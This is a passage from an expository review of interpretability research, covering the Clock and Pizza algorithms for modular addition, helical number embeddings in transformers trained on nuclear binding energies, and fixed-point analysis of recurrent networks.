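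The slices matter because of how the network generalises. In ordinary addition, the embeddings can be evenly spaced along a straight line. The pairs (6, 8) and (5, 9) then have the same midpoint, so a network that has learned $6+8=14$ also gets $5+9$ right. On a circle, two different pairs share a midpoint only at the centre. Pairs with the same answer have midpoints along one line through the centre, and the network has to give the same answer everywhere on that line.

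### The trigonometric algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered small transformers that had grokked modular addition and found an algorithm that adds angles. For a frequency $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/p$. The network embeds each number as a point on a circle:

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad E_b = (\cos wb,\ \sin wb)$$

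It then multiplies coordinates to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\cos wb + \cos wa\sin wb$$

Finally, it scores every possible answer $c$ by

$$Q_c = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc = \cos w(a+b-c)$$

which is largest when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo $p$.

Nanda and colleagues had much more evidence than a plot of the embeddings. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they found waves of three to eight frequencies in the weights, activations and attention patterns. They attributed the multiplication to the attention step and supported their account with ablations.

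Once they knew the finished mechanism, they could also measure how much of it was present at earlier stages of training. Training fell into three phases, which they call memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. The trigonometric mechanism grew gradually during the plateau, and training later removed the parts of the network that had memorised the training pairs. Barez and colleagues describe a later explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising and a generalising circuit compete and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours the more efficient one. This account correctly predicted two new effects. A network that has grokked can lose its test accuracy if training continues on a smaller dataset, and a network trained on a dataset of intermediate size may generalise only partly.

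### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the trigonometric algorithm the Clock and showed that a network with the same kind of embeddings can use a different algorithm. They trained two one-layer transformers with $p=59$. One had ordinary attention, which can weight the input tokens according to their content. The other had constant attention, which always gives the tokens equal weight and so can only add their embeddings together before the MLP. In both networks, the leading principal components of the embeddings formed circles.

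The algorithm they found in the constant-attention network, the Pizza, starts from the midpoint of the two embeddings:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The midpoint lies at half the summed angle, or directly opposite if the cosine in front is negative. The MLP doubles the angle, which makes up for the halving and also removes the ambiguity, since opposite directions become the same direction when we double them. The scores are then

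$$Q_c = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

These scores differ from the Clock's only in the leading factor, which is the length of the midpoint vector. The same step accounts for the slices in Liu and colleagues' map, where opposite slices have the same answer.

The Clock has to multiply its inputs, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which an MLP can easily compute because it sets negative sums to zero. Zhong and colleagues show that absolute values can be used to double an angle, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ stays within about 0.17 of $\cos 2t$ for every angle $t$. The trained MLP does something more complicated. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by listing the MLP's outputs for all inputs, which doesn't show how the MLP does it. The 2024 paper explains that step as a form of numerical integration.

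### A worked example with p = 7

With $p=7$ and $k=1$, consecutive numbers from 0 to 6 lie 51.4 degrees apart on the circle. To add 2 and 4, the Clock adds their angles, 102.9 and 205.7 degrees, to get 308.6 degrees, the angle of 6. The Pizza takes the midpoint of the two embeddings, which lies in the direction of 3, and doubles 3 to get 6.

For 5 and 6, the midpoint lies in the direction of 5.5. Doubling gives 11, which is 4 modulo 7. For 2 and 6, which are more than half a circle apart, the midpoint lies in the direction of 0.5, opposite their average of 4. Doubling gives 1, which is still right, because $2+6=8$, which is 1 modulo 7.

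The weakness of the Pizza algorithm is that the midpoint of two inputs far apart on the circle lies close to the centre. The table shows the length of the midpoint vector and the lead of the right answer over the runner-up.

| Difference between inputs | Length of midpoint | Lead with Pizza | Lead with Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 1 or 6 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| 2 or 5 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
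| 3 or 4 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

A second frequency helps because it places the numbers in a different order around the circle. With $k=2$, inputs that differ by 3 are close together, and their midpoint has length 0.90. If the network adds the Pizza scores from frequencies 1, 2 and 3, the smallest lead for any pair rises from 0.08 to 1.52, much more than three copies of the same circle would give. The Clock also benefits from several frequencies when $p$ is large. With $p=59$ and a single circle, the right answer leads by only 0.006.

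A more serious problem arises when $p$ is even. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10. Adding more Pizza circles can't fix this, because opposite numbers cancel at every odd frequency and share a point at every even one. When they share a point, the scores can't distinguish the answer 8 from the answer 2.

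Zhong and colleagues found a partial remedy in their constant-attention network, even though its $p$ was odd. Each of its three main circles had a companion with twice the frequency, which contributes

$$-\cos w(a-b)\,\cos w(a+b-c)$$

where $w$ still belongs to the main circle. The first factor, with its minus sign, is 1 for opposite inputs, so the companion gives the right answer at full strength exactly where the main circle gives nothing. For nearby inputs it favours wrong answers, so it must have less weight than the main circle. At half weight, the combined strengths for $p=7$ are 0.50, 0.59, 0.73 and 0.67 for differences of 0, 1, 2 and 3. In the trained network the companions mattered little. Zhong and colleagues suggest that they formed early in training to compensate for the weakness of the main circles and later lost most of their influence.

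### Measuring the difference

Since the embeddings look alike, Zhong and colleagues had to distinguish the algorithms by the computation that follows. One measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in $E_a$ and in $E_b$. The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the two gradients are identical and their cosine similarity is 1. In an ideal Clock, the gradient for $E_a$ points at the angle $w(c-b)$ and the gradient for $E_b$ at $w(c-a)$, so their similarity is $\cos w(a-b)$, which averages zero over all pairs.

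Another measure, distance irrelevance, is the share of the spread in the correct answers' scores that remains among input pairs with the same difference $a-b$. It is zero for an ideal Pizza, because the difference completely determines the score. Zhong and colleagues found that values from 0 to 0.4 were typical of Pizza networks and values from 0.4 to 1 were typical of Clocks.

They also truncated the embeddings to two or six principal components. The results for the two networks were:

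| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with the first six components | 91.4% | 100% |

(A footnote in the paper gives 99.7% for the three main circles of the constant-attention network.)

The pattern of errors after truncation is more informative than the overall accuracy. With only one circle, the constant-attention network was right 32.8% of the time, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, as the Pizza predicts. The ordinary-attention network's accuracy did not depend on the difference, but its scores varied with the sum $a+b$, which the Clock does not predict. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the final scoring step is imprecise when only one circle remains. Truncation can therefore help distinguish two algorithms that use the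 same information if they predict different errors.

They also compared the formulas with the scores of the constant-attention network. With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula 75%. The Clock formula fits this well because both formulas contain $\cos w(a+b-c)$. Without the Pizza result for comparison, the 75% fit might have seemed like good evidence that the network uses the Clock algorithm, which it does not.

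The evidence that the constant-attention network uses a Pizza is strong. The evidence that the other network uses a pure Clock is weaker, because its gradient symmetricity is 33%, well above the zero of an ideal Clock. Zhong and colleagues expected hybrids. They trained many networks with attention between constant and ordinary, and saw a shift from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. Wider networks needed a larger share to make this shift. At intermediate shares, some circles in a network might work as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

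Many of the networks had no clean circles. By Zhong and colleagues' criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others had components that looked like lines or like Lissajous curves, the looping figures made by plotting two waves of different frequencies against each other.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* offers an explanation. In a network trained with $p=91$, PCs 1 and 2 had frequency 35, and PCs 3 and 4 had frequency 8. Each pair formed a circle, but PC1 plotted against PC3 gave a Lissajous curve. This is the same artifact as the parabola in the two-circle layer. But it can't be the whole explanation, because any component that is a pure wave gets the maximum score under the criterion of Zhong and colleagues, whatever the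 frequencies of the others. Networks that fail the criterion must therefore have components that are not pure waves. PCA can produce these by mixing two circles of nearly equal variance, or the embeddings may really have another shape.

### One algorithm or two

In 2025, two papers from overlapping groups of researchers argued that the difference between Clock and Pizza had been overstated. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* treats them as two versions of a more abstract procedure, named after the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that a whole number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a set, and the two sets have one member in common. If the remainders are 3 and 10, that member is 10.

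The paper argues that trained networks do something similar with frequencies. Each frequency gives high scores to answers that are close together on its circle, and several frequencies combined give a high score only to the right one. This also explains why networks need few frequencies. If we model the scores as a sum of cosines with random frequencies, about $\ln p$ frequencies give the right answer a lead of more than 15% of the maximum score with probability one half. For $p=91$, that is between four and five frequencies. In experiments with values of $p$ up to several thousand, the number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of $p$.

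The paper accepts that Clock and Pizza still compute the score for each frequency differently. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that networks with constant and with ordinary attention compute the scores in the same way too. They start from earlier evidence that the input to a neuron in the first MLP layer is well described by

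$$\cos(wa+\phi_L) + \cos(wb+\phi_R)$$

If the two phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are equal in every neuron, the inputs to all the neurons of one frequency depend only on $E_a+E_b$, and the points for all pairs $(a,b)$ fill a disc in two dimensions. If the phases are independent, the points form a torus, the surface of a ring, in four dimensions. A Clock would produce a circle instead, because its attention step would already have moved each pair to the angle of its sum.

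To find out, they downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, grouped the neurons by frequency, and applied PCA to the inputs of one group in each. The first two components explained over 99% of the variance in both networks. A Clock's circle would also need only two components, but the points in both networks filled a disc, which counts against the Clock. For comparison, in a network that received the two embeddings side by side, four components each explained about 25% of the variance, as a torus requires. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the phases also had very similar distributions whether attention was constant or ordinary.

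This is good evidence that the ordinary-attention network is more like a Pizza than its name suggests, but it doesn't show that the two algorithms are identical. The theorem about the disc assumes that the neurons follow the formula, which itself excludes a Clock, so the argument depends on how well the formula fits. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention also respond to the summed angle, as they would in a Clock, and conclude that attention acts as a weak nonlinearity.

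Their own comparison of the older measures supports the same conclusion. They use a statistic that is zero when two distributions are the same. Between constant and ordinary attention, it is 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, which they label a very strong difference, and 0.21 for distance irrelevance. Individual networks of the two kinds do overlap on both measures, but their summary that the two kinds are very close under all metrics is hard to accept.

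The disc is also hard to reconcile with the truncation results. If the ordinary-attention network used only the disc, its accuracy on a single circle should depend on the difference between the inputs, but Zhong and colleagues found that it did not. The missing information may lie in the remaining 1% of the variance. Ablating that part and repeating the truncation test would show whether it does. For now, the most plausible account is that ordinary attention adds some multiplication to a network that otherwise averages. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described the recovered algorithm as trigonometric identities that implement modular addition, which fits Clock, Pizza or a mixture of the two.

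### Circles of circles

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, studied a harder version of the task, in which the network has to work out the rule from examples. Each sequence consists of triples $x, y, z$ with

$$z = ax + by \pmod{29}$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ stay the same within a sequence but are never included in the network's input. He et al. trained transformers on some of the 841 possible pairs of coefficients and tested them on others.

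Researchers studied a two-layer transformer that could handle new coefficients. They kept the earlier examples fixed, ran all 841 pairs $(x,y)$ through the network, and recorded the output of one attention head in the first layer, which is one of several units that carry out the attention step in parallel. They joined the outputs at $x$ and $y$ into one vector for each pair and applied PCA. In the plane of the first two components, the pairs formed small circles arranged around a large one. The value of $x$ determined which small circle a pair belonged to, and the value of $y$ determined its place on that circle, with zero at the centre in each case.

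The order of the numbers along these circles becomes visible only if we label each number by its logarithm to base 27, the power to which we must raise 27 to get that number modulo 29. For example, $27^2$ is 4 and $27^3$ is 21. The product of 4 and 21 is 26 modulo 29, which is $27^5$, so multiplying the numbers adds their labels. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) explains that the nonzero numbers modulo a prime form a single cycle under multiplication, just as all the numbers do under addition. A network can therefore multiply by a fixed number by turning a circle through a fixed angle. Someone who labelled the points in counting order would see a circle but would probably miss its purpose.

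The pattern was clear in networks trained on 512 pairs of coefficients, less regular with 256 pairs, and less regular still with 128. The two-layer networks with less regular patterns also failed on new coefficients. In the second layer of the successful network, another head produced similar circles, but their arrangement changed with the coefficients and the position in the sequence. From this, He and colleagues infer that the head has information about the rule.

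Researchers identified two algorithms in these networks. In ratio matching, the network uses an example that is a multiple of the new input. If the examples include the answer for $(2,3)$, the network can double it to get the answer for $(4,6)$. In modular regression, the network combines several examples with suitable multipliers, which works for many more inputs. Two-layer networks used only ratio matching, while four-layer networks switched to modular regression when they had enough examples.

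The circles of circles appeared in both networks, so they could not be used to identify which algorithm a network used. He et al. inferred the algorithms from which inputs the networks got right and from similarities between activations in later layers. They did not test this inference by altering the circles.

### What the circle establishes

A circle in the leading components, with the numbers in a regular order, shows that the network encodes each number as an angle. Adding 1 to the input then rotates the point by a fixed amount. The frequency and order also indicate which operation the encoding suits. For example, equal steps in counting order suit addition, while equal steps in logarithms suit multiplication.

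Much of this circular structure follows from the task. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* predicts embedding shapes for a range of modular tasks, and for addition it predicts a circle. Finding a circle shows that the network has learned the cyclic structure of the numbers, which a network that has only memorised its training pairs need not do. But it doesn't identify the steps that follow, because Clock, Pizza and mixtures of the two can all start from a circle.

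Even rotating $E_a$ does not distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, because both predict the same new answer. The Clock's sum rotates by the same angle as $E_a$. The Pizza's summed direction generally rotates by half that angle, and doubling restores the full amount.

Changing the length of one embedding distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza. In the example with $p=7$, suppose we double the length of the embedding of 4 while adding 2 and 4. The Clock multiplies the embeddings, so all its scores double and the answer remains 6. In the Pizza, the midpoint moves toward the longer vector, from the direction of 3 to about 3.44. Doubling 3.44 gives 6.88, which is closest to 7, so the answer changes to 0. The network never produces an embedding of twice the usual length, so its response to one might be misleading. Gradient symmetricity avoids this problem because it measures the effect of very small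 changes to the embeddings.

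## A helix in networks trained on nuclear data

Researchers know the exact rule for modular addition before they examine a network trained on it. Most scientific data have only an approximate rule, or none that anyone has found. Kitouni and colleagues chose a case in between, the atomic nucleus. Physicists have a formula for it that works fairly well, so researchers can compare a network's components with the formula, and the network might help to explain the formula's remaining errors.

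### The task and the mass formula

A nucleus consists of $Z$ protons and $N$ neutrons, and its binding energy is the energy needed to separate them all. Kitouni and colleagues trained networks on 3,363 nuclei to predict up to ten quantities from $Z$ and $N$: the binding energy, the charge radius, six energies of decay or of removing a particle, and often $Z$ and $N$ themselves. Some of the target values are estimates from trends among neighbouring nuclei, not measurements.

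Each value of $Z$, each value of $N$ and each quantity to predict has its own embedding. The embeddings start out random, so nothing in them initially marks 51 as the successor of 50. The main network was a two-layer transformer with constant attention, as in the networks that used the Pizza algorithm. Ordinary attention led to qualitatively different solutions, with embeddings that were harder to interpret. The final layer is linear, so each prediction is a weighted sum of the activations in the penultimate layer.

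The formula for comparison is the semi-empirical mass formula, which Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker published in 1935. It treats the nucleus as a drop of dense liquid. With $A = Z+N$, it reads

$$E_B = a_V A - a_S A^{2/3} - a_C\frac{Z(Z-1)}{A^{1/3}} - a_A\frac{(N-Z)^2}{A} + \delta(N,Z)$$

The form of the terms comes from theory, and physicists fit the coefficients to measured nuclei. *Least-squares fitting applied to nuclear mass formulas. Resolution by the Gauss-Seidel method* (Mohammed-Azizi and Mouloudj, 2021) fits them to 2,452 nuclei, with $Z^2$ in place of $Z(Z-1)$. The last column of the table applies these coefficients to lead-208, which has 82 protons and 126 neutrons. Energies are in MeV (millions of electronvolts).

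| Term | Reason for it | Lead-208 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume, $a_V A$ | Each particle attracts only its near neighbours, so binding grows with the number of particles | +3,233.6 |
| Surface, $a_S A^{2/3}$ | Particles at the surface have fewer neighbours | −595.4 |
| Coulomb, $a_C Z(Z-1)/A^{1/3}$ | Protons repel one another electrically | −798.5 |
| Asymmetry, $a_A(N-Z)^2/A$ | Identical particles can't share a quantum state, so a surplus of one kind has to fill higher energy levels | −214.3 |
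| Pairing, $\delta$ | Particles of the same kind form pairs, which adds energy if $Z$ and $N$ are both even and subtracts it if both are odd | +0.8 |

The total is 1,626 MeV, about 10 MeV below the measured value. The mass formula has no term for shells of energy levels, and lead-208 is unusually stable because its 82 protons and 126 neutrons each exactly fill a shell. Numbers that fill a shell are called magic numbers, and the other well-established ones are 2, 8, 20, 28 and 50.

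### The helix and its maps

Since a fairly small number of components recovered most of the networks' performance, Kitouni and colleagues looked for structure in the leading ones. In the first three components, the proton embeddings lie along a helix in order of increasing proton number, with PC1 as the axis. The neutron embeddings form a helix too. The ordering persists in networks that are not trained to output $Z$ or $N$.

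They also trained networks on one quantity at a time, and the helix appeared only when that quantity was the binding energy. Networks trained on separation energies, the energies needed to remove one particle, had the clearest split between even and odd numbers. Those trained to output $Z$ and $N$ had no particularly interesting structure. The helix therefore depends on what the network has to predict, and not merely on the fact that its inputs are whole numbers. (The paper also argues that the patterns are too rich to be phantom oscillations, the waves that PCA can produce from data that contain none.)

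A map of PCs 1 and 2 for nuclei with 100 neutrons shows the predicted binding energy rising steadily along PC1. This fits the volume term, because each extra proton raises $A$ by one. Other maps show the plane of PCs 2 and 3 for several fixed values of $N$. For each $N$, binding energy per particle peaks at one value of $Z$ and falls smoothly on either side. The existing nuclei for that $N$ occupy a continuous strip of proton embeddings that includes the peak. Moving along PC1 shifts all the predictions in the plane but leaves their relative values stable.

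Kitouni and colleagues conclude that the proton embeddings must form a continuous curve, because every $N$ needs such a strip, and that a helix is a compact way to do this. Their argument explains the continuity better than the winding, since a straight line is also continuous.

### Changing the helix

To find out what the winding does, Kitouni and colleagues fitted the helix equation to the embeddings for 25 to 80 protons and 40 to 120 neutrons, where the radius is roughly constant. They then changed one parameter at a time and plotted the predicted binding energy per particle against $Z$ or $N$. In the unaltered network, the plot is an arch.

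| Change | Effect on the arch |
|---|---|
| Length up or down by 20% | Moves up or down by a nearly constant amount |
| Radius up or down by 50% | Becomes sharper or flatter |
| Frequency doubled or tripled | Becomes a series of arches |

The effect of the helix's length is consistent with the volume term. If PC1 supplies $A$, stretching the axis by 20% should add the same amount, $0.2\,a_V$ or about 3 MeV per particle, for every nucleus. The paper hypothesizes that the radius controls $a_A$, the coefficient of the asymmetry term, which per particle is $-a_A(N-Z)^2/A^2$ and so is arch-shaped.

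The researchers could not match the helix's frequency to any one term in the mass formula, but the effect of changing the frequency is the most informative result about the algorithm. The parabola in the formula has only one arch. If increasing the frequency makes the predictions repeat, later layers must be using a position on a circle, and the single arch in the unaltered network is one period of a repeating function.

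The main demonstration used a network trained on the mass formula's predictions, because its helix was cleaner than the one from real data. The volume and asymmetry terms are certain to matter in that network, since the formula that generated its training data includes them. The experiment can therefore show how the network computes these terms, but not that a network has found them in real nuclear data. The authors also made the same changes in a network trained on real data, which is a more relevant test of that claim.

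### Order, parity and validation error

Kitouni and colleagues also asked whether structure in the embeddings indicates how well a network predicts nuclei it has not seen. They trained networks on between 10% and 90% of the nuclei, with three random seeds for each fraction. All the networks fitted their training nuclei to within tens of keV (thousands of electronvolts), so training error could not show which ones would predict unseen nuclei well.

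Their first measure, orderedness, is in effect the share of consecutive numbers that appear in the right order along PC1:

$$\text{orderedness} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M-1}\mathbf 1\left(E^i_1 < E^{i+1}_1\right)$$

Here $M$ is the number of embeddings, $E^i_1$ is the position of number $i$ along PC1, and $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A random arrangement would score about one half. The other measure compares distances between embeddings of different parity with distances between embeddings of the same parity:

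$$R_P = \frac{2\,d(\text{even},\text{odd})}{d(\text{even},\text{even}) + d(\text{odd},\text{odd})}$$

where $d$ is the average distance. If an even and an odd number are 6 units apart on average, and two numbers of the same parity 4 units apart, $R_P$ is 1.5.

Networks with lower validation error, the error on nuclei left out of training, had more orderly embeddings and a clearer split between even and odd. However, each point in the published plots groups networks trained on the same fraction of the data. More data would reduce the error in any case, and might separately make the embeddings more orderly. Showing that order itself is a sign of generalisation would require comparing networks trained on equal amounts of data.

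### Matching components to terms

The embeddings are several nonlinear steps away from the output, whereas the penultimate layer feeds into it directly. Kitouni and colleagues applied PCA to that layer's activations and compared each component with the terms of the mass formula and its refinements. If $x$ lists a component's values for all nuclei and $y$ lists the values of a physical term, their cosine similarity is

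$$\text{sim}(x,y) = \frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

The paper highlights three matches, with components numbered from 0. Its PC0 rises with $Z$ and $N$, like the volume term. PC6 alternates between even and odd numbers, like the pairing term. PC4 has a staircase pattern that resembles a correction for shells, built from

$$P = \frac{\nu_N\,\nu_Z}{\nu_N+\nu_Z}$$

where $\nu_N$ and $\nu_Z$ are the distances of $N$ and $Z$ from the nearest magic number. For 60 protons and 90 neutrons, the nearest magic numbers are 50 and 82, so the distances are 10 and 8 and $P$ is about 4.4.

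The paper does not report the cosine similarities of these matches or a chance baseline. A search through many components and about a dozen terms will turn up some resemblances, so we need to know how good the best match would be for random patterns of similar smoothness. The volume match is the least distinctive, because a component that resembles the volume term also resembles the surface term. If $A$ is spread evenly from zero upward, the cosine similarity between $A$ and $A^{2/3}$ is 0.99. The pairing match is more convincing, because a pattern that flips at every step has almost no overlap with a smooth one.

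The prediction is a weighted sum of these components, so any network that predicts well must have the volume, pairing and shell patterns somewhere in the sum. Even a perfect match between a component and one of these patterns would therefore reveal little about the earlier steps of the algorithm. The matches do suggest that PCA partly separates the patterns from one another.

*The DNA of nuclear models* (Richardson, Trifinopoulos and Williams, 2025), which shares two authors with the earlier study, examined this separation again in a simpler network trained only on binding energies. It fitted formulas to the components instead of looking for the most similar term. The first two components together were close to the entire mass formula, apart from shell effects. Fitting the third required an extra term proportional to $|Z-N|/A$, and the fifth overlapped with pairing. So physical terms and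 components do not correspond one to one, at least in this network.

### A formula from two components

Kitouni and colleagues also tried to turn the penultimate components into a new formula. They used symbolic regression, a search through combinations of simple mathematical operations, to express each component in terms of $Z$ and $N$. They then fitted a weighted sum of the expressions to the binding energies. Two components, PC0 and PC2 in the paper's numbering, were enough for most of the prediction. With the constants multiplied out and rounded, the binding energy in MeV is

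$$(7.926 - 0.0000881\,Z^2)\,A' + 95.8 - 171.3\times 0.97^N$$

where $A'$ is the number of particles plus a small wave, $2.5\sin(0.2Z - 0.13N + 0.25)$.

Some of the formula can be interpreted physically. The factor in front of $A'$ starts at about 7.9 MeV per particle and falls as $Z$ grows, much as electrical repulsion would require. The sine stays constant when $N$ rises by about 1.5 for every extra proton. Stable heavy nuclei lie in a band that runs roughly in this direction, so the sine varies mostly across the band. For lead-208 the formula gives 1,622 MeV, which is slightly further from the measured value than the refitted mass formula's prediction. The authors call their formula less interpretable than the mass formula.

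They report a root-mean-square error of about 4,600 keV, against 8,000 keV for the mass formula on the same nuclei. That baseline is surprisingly poor. *NuCLR*, an earlier paper from the same group (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2023), gives about 3,000 keV for the fitted mass formula, as do Richardson and colleagues. Mohammed-Azizi and Mouloudj obtained 3,060 keV by refitting four coefficients. The sets of nuclei differ, so these figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to make it doubtful that the new formula would beat a mass formula fitted to the same data.

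Kitouni and colleagues also report that symbolic regression applied directly to the binding energies did considerably worse with the same number of free parameters, and they infer that the network's components make the search easier. But direct regression can do well in other settings. For nuclei with 12 to 50 protons, *Discovering Nuclear Models from Symbolic Machine Learning* (2024) reports errors of 6.17 MeV for one directly regressed model and 0.99 MeV for another, compared with 5.08 MeV for a liquid-drop formula. The advantage of using the network's components may therefore depend on the search method and the allowed complexity of the formula.

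### How much of the algorithm was recovered

The conclusion of the 2024 paper claims "a full description of the algorithms used by the model", but its appendix on the helix more accurately says that "the full picture is not completely clear yet". The paper explains what three parameters of the helix do, but not the steps by which later layers combine a proton embedding with a neutron embedding. Kitouni's undated project page, *Reverse-engineering a Transformer Trained on Nuclear Physics*, likewise describes the reverse-engineering of the group's earlier network as still in progress.

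The helix is also not necessary for the task. Kitouni and colleagues trained a network without weight decay, and its embeddings formed a continuous curve that was not a helix, but it performed roughly as well on test data. Other random seeds gave similar results. The researchers suggest that weight decay favours a curve that circles zero, which keeps the embeddings short while leaving enough distance between neighbours.

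The numbers 1 to 118 can be represented by much shorter vectors on a circle than on a straight line. If consecutive numbers are one unit apart, the squared lengths of the vectors add up to about 137,000 on a line centred on zero. On a circle with 31 places, which the numbers go round almost four times, the total is only about 2,900. Numbers 31 apart then share a place, so the network also needs the axis of the helix to tell them apart.

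Richardson and colleagues explain why such sharing does no harm. In their network, the proton and neutron embeddings form a double helix in the three leading components, with nearly parallel axes. Adding the two positions along the axis gives $A$, and hence the volume term. The asymmetry term depends mainly on $Z-N$, which stays the same when $Z$ and $N$ both rise by one, so the same arrangement can repeat along the axis. One turn needs only enough positions to give each value of $Z-N$ that occurs its own angle.

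The difference can then come from products of coordinates, as in the Clock algorithm. Let $\omega$ be the angle per step and $\rho$ the radius. Suppose that the helices wind in opposite directions, with the proton number at $(z_2,z_3)=\rho(\cos\omega Z,\ \sin\omega Z)$ and the neutron number at $(n_2,n_3)=\rho(\cos\omega N,\ -\sin\omega N)$. Then

$$z_2n_2 - z_3n_3 = \rho^2\cos\omega(Z-N)$$
$$z_2n_3 + z_3n_2 = \rho^2\sin\omega(Z-N)$$

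If they wind in the same direction, two of the signs change. With 31 places per turn, $\omega$ is 11.6 degrees, and every nucleus with eight more neutrons than protons has an angle of −93 degrees, whether it is light or heavy.

Richardson and colleagues' network has no attention step to multiply coordinates, so they cite Zhong and colleagues' derivation of how sums and simple nonlinear steps can do the same job, as in the Pizza algorithm. The result is then proportional to $\rho$ instead of $\rho^2$. When they froze the trained network and rescaled the radius, the asymmetry term changed in proportion. Rescaling PC1 also changed the volume term in proportion.

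This is a full candidate algorithm because it predicts how much the output changes. However, the paper reports the agreement only as formulas, without measured values. And because the network is made of weighted sums and a rule that sets negative sums to zero, its output will often scale roughly in proportion to its input, whatever it computes. The paper also does not trace how later layers turn the angle into $(Z-N)^2$ and divide it by $A$.

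A sharper test would be to rotate only the proton helix by one step, without moving it along its axis. Later layers should then compute the asymmetry term with $Z+1$ but the volume term still with $Z$, and the peak of the arch for each $N$ should move by about one proton. The helix equation includes a phase for this purpose, but neither paper describes such a rotation.

The group's earlier interpretation of the spirals shows why a plot alone was not enough to explain them. In 2023, *NuCLR* described each turn as one nuclear shell, with the four largest magic numbers at peaks of PC2, and left the pattern's meaning to further work. Its network predicted several quantities at once. Richardson and colleagues found no such role for magic numbers in their network's embeddings, and attribute the earlier pattern to training on separation energies, in which shells matter more. Similar spirals thus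 suggested filled shells in 2023, a continuous strip of nuclei in 2024 and the difference $Z-N$ in 2025.

### A pattern in the smaller components

The most useful result for physics came from penultimate components with less variance. Richardson and colleagues found that those after the third were nearly all of the form

$$F_Z(Z) + F_N(N)$$

which is one amount that depends only on the number of protons plus another that depends only on the number of neutrons. The sum of all these components fitted this form with an error of about 100 keV. Apart from its slow decline with $A$, the pairing term has the form too, since it is proportional to $(-1)^Z + (-1)^N$.

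Robert Jaffe and co-workers described this regularity in 1969, and Richardson and colleagues call it Jaffe factorization. It holds approximately within a small region of the nuclear chart, where the energy levels of single protons and neutrons change little from one nucleus to the next. It implies that a nucleus with the same $Z$ or $N$ is more useful for estimating a missing value than one that differs in both.

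They checked this without the network by taking WS4, a leading physics model, and correcting its prediction for each nucleus using its errors on neighbouring nuclei.

| Neighbours used for the correction | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 279 keV |
| Same $Z$ or $N$, one step away | 175 keV |
| Same $Z$ or $N$, two steps away | 186 keV |
| Diagonal, one step away in both | 277 keV |
| All within two steps, with separate corrections for $Z$ and $N$ | 115 keV |

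The diagonal neighbours are closer than those two steps away in a single direction, but they give almost no improvement. This is strong evidence that the regularity holds for real nuclei. It is less certain that the network computes with this regularity, because the evidence for that comes from a fit to the components and not an intervention on them.

In *Neural Operators as Efficient Function Interpolators*, Niarchos, Sirbu and Trifinopoulos (2026) trained 30 networks of a newer kind to correct WS4. The combined prediction had an error of 198 keV on nuclei left out of training. They note that the local Jaffe corrections get below 120 keV on the same evaluation set, also without using the target nucleus to predict itself. Richardson and colleagues' network fitted nuclei to within 10 keV, but these were its own training nuclei, so that figure does not measure how well it predicts new ones.

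## Lines, simplexes and fixed points in recurrent networks

The networks trained on addition and nuclear data produce each answer in a single pass. A recurrent network such as Elman's applies the same rule to each new piece of input:

$$h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x_t)$$

Here the state $h_t$ is the hidden activation at step $t$, and $x_t$ is the next input. Elman's plots show only the paths the state took on particular sentences. With the trained weights, we can also use the rule $F$ to compute where the state would go from any other point.

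$F$ is nonlinear and acts on hundreds of numbers, so we learn little from its formula alone. In *Opening the Black Box* (2012; published in *Neural Computation* in 2013), Sussillo and Barak showed how to break $F$ into simpler parts by finding states that barely move and replacing $F$ with a linear rule near each of them.

### From fixed points to eigenvalues

We first hold the input at a constant value $x^*$, often zero, and search for states that minimise

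$$q(h) = \tfrac12\lVert F(h, x^*) - h\rVert^2$$

which is half the squared distance the state moves in one step. A state with $q=0$ is a fixed point. If $q$ is small but not zero, the state is a slow point, which may drift so little during the task that we can treat it as fixed. We repeat the search from many states that the network visits while doing its task. Simply running the network until it settles would find only the stable points, and the unstable ones often matter too.

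Close to a fixed point $h^*$, a small displacement $\Delta h = h - h^*$ follows an approximately linear rule:

$$\Delta h_{t+1} \approx J\,\Delta h_t + B\,(x_t - x^*)$$

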